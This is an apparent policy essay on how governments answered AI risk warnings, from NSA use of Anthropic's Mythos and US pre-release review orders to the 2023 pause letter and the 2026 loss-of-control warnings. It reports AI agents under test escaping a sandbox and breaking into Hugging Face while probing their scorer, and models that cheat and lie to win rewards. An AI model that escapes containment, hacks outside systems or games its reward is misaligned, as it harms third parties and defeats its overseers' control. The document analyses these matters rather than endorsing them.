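The American news site Axios, cited by The Decoder, reported that British intelligence services also had access, through the AI Security Institute. If that is right, a body that tests models for danger also gave spies a way to use one. Testing and acquisition are therefore harder to separate for hacking than for biology, where testing a model in a government laboratory does not give the state a weapon.

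In early June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to a summary of the report in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Nobody has established whether the NSA has used it in a live operation. TechRepublic gives a more cautious account, in which the agency first used the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, before it began exploring offensive use.

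On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to seek a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Agencies had 120 days to speed up their purchasing and 90 days to plan for more computing power. The memorandum replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had also called for faster adoption.

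Trump's stated reasons were bureaucracy, dependence on single suppliers, and competitors who were using AI for military purposes. He did not mention criminals with Mythos. In CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen explains the concern about suppliers by noting that the United States is a leading customer for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. Trump therefore told agencies to ensure that no company could switch off or weaken a system the military relies on, which looks like a lesson from the quarrel with Anthropic.

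He also required that any AI system the agencies adopt be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what it does and correct it. Officials thus treat control as something a supplier can deliver and an agency can check. That is reasonable enough for a tool that searches for software flaws under supervision, though people who believe that a strong enough system can't be controlled would call it a mistake.

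Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a later model, during the supply chain dispute (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 23 June 2026). At the time, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, was warning that advanced AI could soon speed up both attack and defence. A government that cared only about gaining this capability would probably have settled the dispute by then.

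### Government review before release

Three days before the memorandum, on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let the government see their strongest models early. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the arrangement in stages:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking.
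2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is good enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that volunteers gives the government access to that model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The government helps the developer to choose those partners.

The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. An early draft would have made the scheme mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and another would have given the government 90 days.

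This is the strongest case of a warning changing policy. Tom's Hardware calls the order a clear response to Mythos Preview and similar models, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says that Anthropic's release and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reshaped the administration's approach. Hacking ability is the order's only criterion for which models qualify, whereas Biden's 2023 order also covered biological weapons and models that might evade human control.

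Making the NSA's director the judge of whether a model is dangerous is awkward, because the director has traditionally also commanded Cyber Command and would therefore have a use for such a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the window will give agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. It adds that a government store of model details and software flaws could itself attract hackers.

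Government actions soon made the word "voluntary" doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

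Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but OpenAI's own statement supports its account of the GPT-5.6 delay. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article.)

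The framework was in place before OpenAI rated Astra "Critical". Any federal request to examine Astra would have followed a procedure prompted by the Mythos warning, so it would be poor evidence of how officials reacted to the new rating.

### China's response

Chinese state hackers seem to have used American AI before either warning. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude that September to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Beijing also has an established supply of software flaws, because Chinese law has required companies since 2021 to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. American analysts suspect that the security services see the reports.

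Little is public about how China's government reacted to Mythos. Fudan University (2026) published an analysis of the American response in Shanghai on 24 June. It treats the executive order and the military memorandum together, and concludes that Washington has not given up its preference for innovation and light regulation. A university does not speak for the government, but the analysis suggests how the review order can look from China. An American official may think of the order as protection for hospitals and banks, while a Chinese reader sees it next to an instruction, signed the same week, to arm the military with the best models.

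Chinese developers could not get Mythos Preview from Anthropic, which chose who had access and had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its products in 2025. They could build a rival model or copy an American one. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to help American companies resist "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. A warning probably changes these developers' plans very little. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and a company that wants to sell a good programming assistant will make it better at finding software flaws whether or not it cares about hacking.

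### Whether governments only wanted to patch their systems

Much of the evidence fits the explanation that a government might want these models only to repair its own software before criminals attack it. The NSA reportedly started with its own systems. The June order lists many defensive measures, including a clearing house to find flaws and distribute fixes, and better access to security tools for rural hospitals and local utilities. In July the agency that protects civilian government networks was scanning government code with Mythos, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (2026).

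| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Does a wish to patch explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| April | The NSA used Mythos Preview on its own systems | Yes |
| April | British intelligence services reportedly had access | Perhaps |
| 2 June | Trump asked for 30 days' early access to the strongest models | Largely |
| Early June | The *Financial Times* reported offensive use at the NSA | No |
| 5 June | Trump ordered wide adoption by military and intelligence staff | Only in part |
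| 12 June | The Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals | Hardly |
| 26 June | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Yes |
| July | The civilian cyber agency scanned government code | Yes |

The order of 12 June is hardest to explain as a defensive measure. Americans and foreigners run much of the same software, so a German bank that uses the model to find and report a flaw helps American banks too. Cutting off foreigners keeps the model from hostile hackers, but also from allies who would have used it to fix flaws.

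A government that buys a model purely for defence can still use it to attack. If the NSA finds a flaw in Microsoft's software, it can report the flaw or save it for use against Iran, and outsiders will not know which it chose. The clearing house should push officials towards repair, since its job is to get fixes out, but the June order does not specify what happens to flaws that an intelligence agency finds itself. A rival has to plan for the possibility that the agency keeps some.

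The warnings seem to have influenced review of the models more than their acquisition. Without Anthropic's announcement, the June order would probably have come later or not at all. But the NSA's work includes breaking into foreign networks, so it would have wanted Mythos Preview for its abilities even without the warnings.

Anthropic limited the model to a few organisations to reduce the risk of misuse, which may also have made it more useful to the NSA. If everyone could search the same programs with the model, others would soon find and fix the flaws the NSA found. With access limited, those flaws are likely to stay secret for longer. This advantage shrinks when competing developers produce comparable models, which may take only months at the pace the AI Security Institute has measured.

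## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement and what followed them

Anthropic and OpenAI were selling the models whose hacking skills they warned about, but the two best-known public warnings of 2023 came from non-profit organisations. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to pause training of more powerful models. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People usually remember both as warnings that AI could escape human control, and both reached heads of government, so they are a fair test of whether such warnings describe anything a state would want.

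### The pause letter

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions.

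The 2023 pause letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond reasonable doubt. Other AI research could continue.

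An official looking for something a state could gain from AI would have found little in the pause letter. It mentions no enemy or weapon, and describes a race between companies that cannot control the systems they build. Its claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, for which the institute cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, comes closest to advertising the technology.

The institute argued that society can stop a dangerous technology, and gave as examples human cloning, changes to inheritable human genes, eugenics, and "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. As with mirror bacteria, states lost little by giving up most of these.

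More than 27,000 people had signed the pause letter by early May. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). Three Google DeepMind researchers signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute listed. The institute (2023) acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with it completely and that pranksters had added some names before it tightened its checks. A signature is therefore poor evidence of what a particular person feared.

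### The extinction statement

The signatories of the 22-word May statement held that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say how AI might cause extinction, who would be to blame, or what anyone should do. The Center for AI Safety explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. The center wrote in its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that it hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice without seeming like cranks.

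The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three chief executives who had not signed the March letter: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The executives signed the statement but not the letter because the letter would have obliged their companies to stop work, while the statement obliged them to do nothing.

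The extinction statement did not say how AI might cause extinction, so readers supplied their own explanations. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) presented it as a call for limits to keep AI from taking control over humans. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, looked for an explanation on the Center for AI Safety's website and concluded in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct* that the center's main worry appeared to be chemical weapons.

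His reading was a fair one. The website then listed eight risks, which DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* gives in order:

1. weaponisation
2. misinformation
3. proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a badly chosen target at people's expense
4. enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on machines
5. value lock-in, in which a small group uses AI to entrench its own rule
6. emergent goals that nobody intended
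7. deception by AI systems
8. power-seeking by AI systems

About half of the list concerns control, but weaponisation comes first and was the first risk journalists picked up. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* gives the example of drug-discovery software that could help to make chemical weapons, and Reynolds (2023), in *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction*, adds aerial combat. According to Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, when CBS asked Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, how the danger might arise, he also mentioned AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics.

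The list goes back to a 2022 research paper by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, which the Future of Life Institute had cited in the first footnote of its letter. Under weaponisation, they wrote that the nation with the most intelligent AI systems could have a strategic advantage, and that other nations might therefore find it hard not to build AI weapons. Under power-seeking, they quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. They meant these points to explain why the danger would be hard to avoid, but a defence official who followed the footnote would also have found AI described there as a prize for states to win.

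The Center for AI Safety kept much the same order afterwards. In June its newsletter summarised a new overview of catastrophic risks, beginning with malicious actors. Its current page about risk lists malicious use first, followed by an AI race, accidents within organisations, and finally "rogue AIs". There the center also describes power-seeking AI as only one of several routes to catastrophe. So the center was warning about misuse and loss of control together, and did not put uncontrollability first in the statement or in the material behind it.

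Almost all of its remedies for malicious use try to deny people dangerous capabilities, for example by screening customers, limiting access to dangerous models and controlling exports. None requires a government to own the dangerous capability. Only the section on racing proposes a remedy that does, which is public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project between nations.

The comparison with nuclear war involves a weapon that states want, whereas hardly any state wants a pandemic. The headline of the center's press release mentioned nuclear war but not pandemics. Hendrycks added that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. He was presumably thinking of later calls for international control, since the conversations that Szilard, Frisch and Peierls had with their governments before the bomb existed helped to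 produce it.

### What happened up to the end of 2024

Musk announced an AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after the letter. The letter did not prompt him to found it, because he had registered the company in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter's date. His fear of losing control of AI may well have been one of the causes. He had warned about it publicly since 2014, and in July he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would build it himself and try to do so well. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium".

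Musk also had commercial reasons. He had fallen out with OpenAI, and ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot. By September 2024 xAI was running 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis. Still, Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, believed the warning and joined the race, which is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's hope that people who accept such a warning will feel less need to hurry.

Britain's response began before the May statement. On 24 April 2023 ministers announced a taskforce with £100 million to help the country build and adopt safe AI. They spoke of "sovereign" capability, meaning AI that Britain would not have to get from abroad, so the taskforce started out partly as a project to acquire AI. In late May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, raised AI with the other G7 leaders and then met the heads of leading AI companies to discuss dangers that included "existential threats".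 The statement appeared the following week. Sunak shared it on Twitter a day later, as Reynolds reported, and said that the government was "looking very carefully" at it.

In June 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge of the government's AI taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in April urging people to slow the race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce turned to testing models for danger, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. The government had chosen misuse and loss of control as the subjects of the summit, which took place at Bletchley Park that month. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration.

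The warnings of that spring very plausibly caused the summit and the taskforce's change of direction. The May statement deserves less of the credit, since Sunak was already meeting the companies and ChatGPT had put AI on governments' agendas. The effect was the opposite of what the prize reading predicts, because ministers had set up the taskforce to help Britain build AI and it ended up examining AI built by others. But Britain gave up little by this choice, since it had little prospect of winning a race to superintelligence. It was also buying a supercomputer for AI research, with money that the chancellor had announced a week before the letter.

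No leading developer paused. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as an answer to the letter's demand. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, which it released in December. Stability AI, whose founder had signed the letter, released a new language model within a month, but the model was far too small for the letter to cover.

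In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but it broke up the team responsible in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This was a kind of conditional pause, with the companies policing their own compliance. It probably resulted more from the Bletchley summit than from the pause letter, though the 2023 warnings had helped bring about that summit.

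Governments' interest in extinction risk then faded. According to Brookings, safety dominated the international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025.

### Whether warnings helped to found AI companies

A harsher charge against loss-of-control warnings is that they drew people into building AI. Altman made it in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning for years that AI could kill everyone. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

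The remark was partly a jab at a critic, and it conveniently spread the responsibility for AGI. But independent evidence supports parts of it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had won a prize from Yudkowsky's institute. At the institute's 2010 conference, he and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with making the connection, and traces the idea for OpenAI partly to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. Legg had certainly absorbed the warning, because in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century.

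Yudkowsky had also given these people a reason to want to build advanced AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts that he started his institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, which he thought could do enormous good. He wrote that the first AI able to improve itself would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power" over the world. Readers who believed that, and who thought a careful builder could make the system safe, had a strong reason to build it themselves. Yudkowsky later argued that nobody knows how to do it safely, which removes that reason, but by then both DeepMind and OpenAI existed.

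OpenAI's founding is better evidence than the tweet. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Musk, in an email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Altman believed a loss-of-control warning and gave the need to beat a rival as his reason to build, and a government could reason the same way.

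*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, turns such cases into a general theory. It argues that warnings of doom and progress in AI spread each other, much as the parasite Toxoplasma passes back and forth between cats and their prey. Altman's remark is its only documented case of a warning speeding up AI. Its suggestion that engineers and investors who hear about doom "might decide" that AI is an exciting problem or a huge opportunity is a guess. It has better evidence that progress in AI spreads warnings, since Yudkowsky got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after AI had improved dramatically. The author claims to be confident in the individual facts but less so in the theory.

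Several people who replied to the essay thought that the profit motive now far outweighs any such effect. One joked that investors reason that a machine strong enough to kill us all is strong enough to make us billionaires. Another doubted that OpenAI had made a pivotal difference to progress, whatever had inspired its founders, and a third compared blaming the warnings to blaming Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima. Someone else thought that OpenAI had sped up progress, and that each additional company founded out of concern for safety had made coordination harder.

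We don't know how AI would have developed without the warnings, which makes their effect hard to judge. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors, in 2017 while working on translation, not in response to warnings about extinction. But it was OpenAI that released ChatGPT, and Google rushed out a chatbot in response. The warnings probably affected who led the race and perhaps brought it forward somewhat. They mattered most around 2010, when hardly anybody would pay for research on AGI and one introduction to a funder could make a difference. By 2023, a government or investor could see what AI was worth by opening ChatGPT.

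### Extinction as advertising

Some critics thought the companies' leaders signed the extinction statement because it made their products sound impressive. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing". He argued that if AI is powerful enough to end humanity, a firm that doesn't use it will expect to fall behind. He also thought that worrying about a distant catastrophe costs companies much less than fixing the bias, errors and job losses that AI already causes. He pointed to Altman's warning to the European Union that OpenAI might leave if its regulations became too burdensome as a sign of the companies' real priorities.

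Calo believed most of the signatories he knew were sincere, and many had nothing to sell. Hinton had just left Google. The press release also lists the former president of Estonia, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Academics may gain attention or grants from a frightening subject, but most of these people were already known for their work in other fields.

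The people with the most to sell generally avoided warning of extinction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Altman changed his tone as OpenAI grew, and his essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, does not mention extinction. If such warnings helped sell AI, he would have had little reason to drop them. They may have been more useful earlier, when OpenAI was a small laboratory trying to attract investors and researchers.

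Another objection is that the signatories did not act as if they believed what they had signed. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a rogue AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, partly because AI depends on people for its power and chips. They say that anybody who found extinction by AI plausible should want to stop all AI research, and that most researchers clearly do not. But someone can expect a catastrophe and still try to win, as Altman's email to Musk and Bueno de Mesquita's model show. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so a stake in AI does not determine which side a person takes.)

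In judging what a state might gain, a warning's effect matters more than its sincerity, because an honest warning can make AI look as attractive as a cynical one can. Calo imagined American policymakers hearing that AI poses existential risks and deciding that they had "better not let China beat us to it". The May statement left room for that reaction, since a policymaker who assumed, like Cristianini, that the main danger was weapons could sensibly want to have them first. The pause letter left much less room, because its signatories began by complaining that even the builders could not reliably control their systems.

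No American official is known to have drawn Calo's conclusion from either text by the end of 2024. In November 2024, Helberg attributed the call for a Manhattan-style programme to rivalry with China. The people known to have heard a loss-of-control warning and then tried to build such systems first were company founders, who thought they would be more careful than Google or OpenAI. The letter's claim that not even their creators can control such systems was meant to counter that belief. Musk had already registered his own AI company when he signed the letter.

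## Loss-of-control warnings in 2025 and 2026 and official replies

The signatories of the 2023 pause letter criticized the AI laboratories of the time, so a founder such as Musk could agree with them and still expect to do better himself. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title implies that no one could do better.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how engineers make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, rather than writing goals into it, and they cannot tell from those numbers what the model will pursue once it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think its aims would almost certainly differ from its makers', that a superintelligence pursuing them would use up what people need to live, and that people would lose any fight to stop it.

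Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to systems built with anything like current methods and understanding. An official who accepts it can still hope that his scientists will discover a better method, but not that more careful engineers will succeed with the present one. Tan's saviour premium depends on that second hope. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to stop such work everywhere, and they would have governments destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort. A reader who believed them would have no reason to build a superintelligence and a strong reason to attack anyone who tried.

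The next month the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, along with a poll of Americans. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, but also Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, former national security adviser Susan Rice, and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. Karnofsky had expected people in national security who heard about a dangerous technology to want to build it first. Rice and Mullen are exceptions, though both had left office and gave up nothing by signing. Altman and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one.

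The statement's preamble still lists national security risks, which a reader could take as a misuse warning. But the ban would apply to every builder, so no state would be the rightful owner of a superintelligence.

Some American politicians had raised the risk of losing control of AI before *If Anyone Builds It* came out. The book's website collects their remarks on a page titled *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* One politician said in the summer of 2025 that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". Another asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, a worry that could lead to a treaty or to a hurried attempt to beat them. The remarks were chosen to support the book's case, so they show that politicians can say such things in public, but not how many believe them.

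### Soares's complaint about tamer warnings

Soares thought politicians were readier for this message than the people advising them assumed. He had been meeting congressional staff since summer 2023, and their reactions were a large part of why he suggested the book to Yudkowsky. In 2025 he complained that many people who privately fear superintelligence warn officials about AI-aided bioweapons instead, because that sounds more respectable.

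One case he discussed was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. He had advised its supporters to say plainly that it was about extinction. In *Fortune*, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) instead described the bill as aimed at people who use AI for "nefarious purposes", such as cyberattacks or perfecting biological weapons. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

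Soares argued that the tamer story uses up the little time an official will give and can create opponents among people who would agree about extinction but dislike rules for ordinary products. He also thought that listeners may sense the speaker is holding something back, and that a bill mainly requiring safety reports from companies implies that reports would solve the problem. He said advocates who tried the frank version often sounded ashamed of it, so their failures were a poor test of it.

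Other people working on AI risk disagreed with Soares, and they had good arguments. A stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and the AI companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would have fought it harder. It is also hard to name anyone who would have switched to supporting it. Soares recalled that he too had thought an extinction bill was less likely to pass, though he expected it to improve the public conversation. One person who had helped to write a 2023 report on AI remembered fierce resistance to the words "extinction" and even "AGI", but agreed with Soares that the resistance had gone by 2025. Several people credited this change more to better AI models than to anyone's candour.

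Another objection appeals to honesty, as Soares does. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% but thinks a badly designed halt would make things worse cannot sincerely tell a senator that the whole enterprise should simply stop.

New York's RAISE Act offers some support for the tamer approach. Its sponsors wrote, in a statement published by the New York State Senate, that scientists keep warning about AI that could "conduct devastating cyberattacks, produce bioweapons, or commit severe financial crimes". People commit all of those acts, using AI as a tool. The act became law and takes effect in January 2027.

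Nobody in this dispute was mainly worried about arms races. The tamer warnings, about misuse by criminals, probably do little to start a race between states. But when an official later says that America must beat China, an advocate who has warned only about hackers and amateur biologists has given that official no reason to think that winning could be dangerous.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

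Until the summer of 2026, people who warned about loss of control relied mostly on laboratory tests and forecasts. Then, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI had been measuring how well the agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack when they escaped a supposedly isolated environment and reached the internet. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also got into four other public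 services.

This was a loss of control under the broad definition in the European code of practice, because OpenAI had not directed the attack and did not stop it in time. It did not meet the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use, since OpenAI regained control without enormous cost. A sceptic can add that the company had told the agents to hack, so their doing so is not very surprising. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer, and at least Meta's began with a mistake in setting up a test.

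Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American government's AI testing centre from 2024 to 2026, thinks the incident was closer than that to an attempted AI takeover. In his reading, it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and mainly lacked two escalations: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they did not aim for complete control.

An intelligence agency could draw two lessons from the break-in. The first is that hundreds of cooperating agents can get into a well-known technology company, a capability a hacking unit would want. The second is that an agency using such agents against a foreign target might find out what they had attacked only after the victim did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The misuse warnings about Mythos Preview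 did not include this risk, because in those scenarios the hacker always knows whom he is attacking.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Also in July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the American government to build the means to pace AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A government could want this ability to slow development even if it had no plans to use it yet.

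The warnings became blunter in the second week of September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collects several of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (giving AI the aims its makers intend) well enough to keep growing at top speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

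In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up. As recently as January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first, and he asked Washington to exempt the companies from competition law so that they could attempt the second. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

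Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in 2025 that America must win the AI war, changed his position even more. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he posted an essay saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely.

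Wang also expected new models to speed up research in nearly every field, including weapons. A defence official could skim that passage and read no further, as Karnofsky's friend did.

Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models at once and negotiating with China to make the halt international. In a second post, Wang defended Meta's record, noting that it had delayed its Muse model for months. He also cited Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers and less to AI that improves itself.

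Christiano gave the most detailed warning, in three public lectures in November. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. If companies developed AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would put the chance at about 50%. He stressed that nobody has a model or past cases from which to calculate such a number.

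Christiano worries because developers train models by rewarding high scores, and models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He would slow AI development now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions to stop quickly later. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking only for himself.

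These people know the systems better than any outsider, so their warnings carry weight that the 2010 conference talks lacked. Most of them also earn their living from the systems, and OpenAI announced its most powerful model the same week its chief scientist warned about speed. The New York legislator Alex Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits. Coxon gave up his job to make his warning, so it is the hardest to dismiss as marketing.

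### How American officials answered

An official can deny the danger, accept it and want to stop or slow down, or accept it and race anyway. The table sorts the main American replies from the autumn of 2026.

| When | Who | Reply | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | America cannot pause because China will not | Race, with no view on the danger |
| 13 September | President Trump | The critics raise "things that won't happen" | Denial, and race |
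| Mid-September | Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House | Some safety measures, but no loss of the lead over China | Acceptance with a race |
| Mid-September | Hakeem Jeffries, House Democratic leader | Slow the pace of development | Acceptance with a slowdown |
| 23 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Acceptance with a pause |
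| 29 September | Trump and six companies | A voluntary accord on controls and audits | Acceptance with a race |
| November | Trump | "Moderate" rules that do not destroy value | Acceptance with a race |

Bessent's reply best shows how a loss-of-control warning can fail. If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters." In the race models' terms, he puts the winner's advantage at its maximum and is certain that the rival will race. A state in that position pauses only if its fear of losing control is enormous. Slightly more fear would therefore not change Bessent's position, but evidence that China would pause might.

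He returned to the subject on 20 November, after Trump and Xi had discussed human control of military AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports him as saying that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He answered concerns about control with a misuse warning about a hostile state, much as Aschenbrenner had. He also left out the best-known AI attack of the year, which OpenAI's own agents had carried out.

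Trump qualified his denial. On 13 September he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" but allowed that the government could put up guardrails, and later that day he said, "I'm not downplaying" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he called the demands for restrictions "a sick conspiracy", according to the headline of Edelson's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026). At the United Nations on 22 September he promised to encourage superintelligence and not to rein it in. By November he was telling reporters that AI was "almost completely good" but that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

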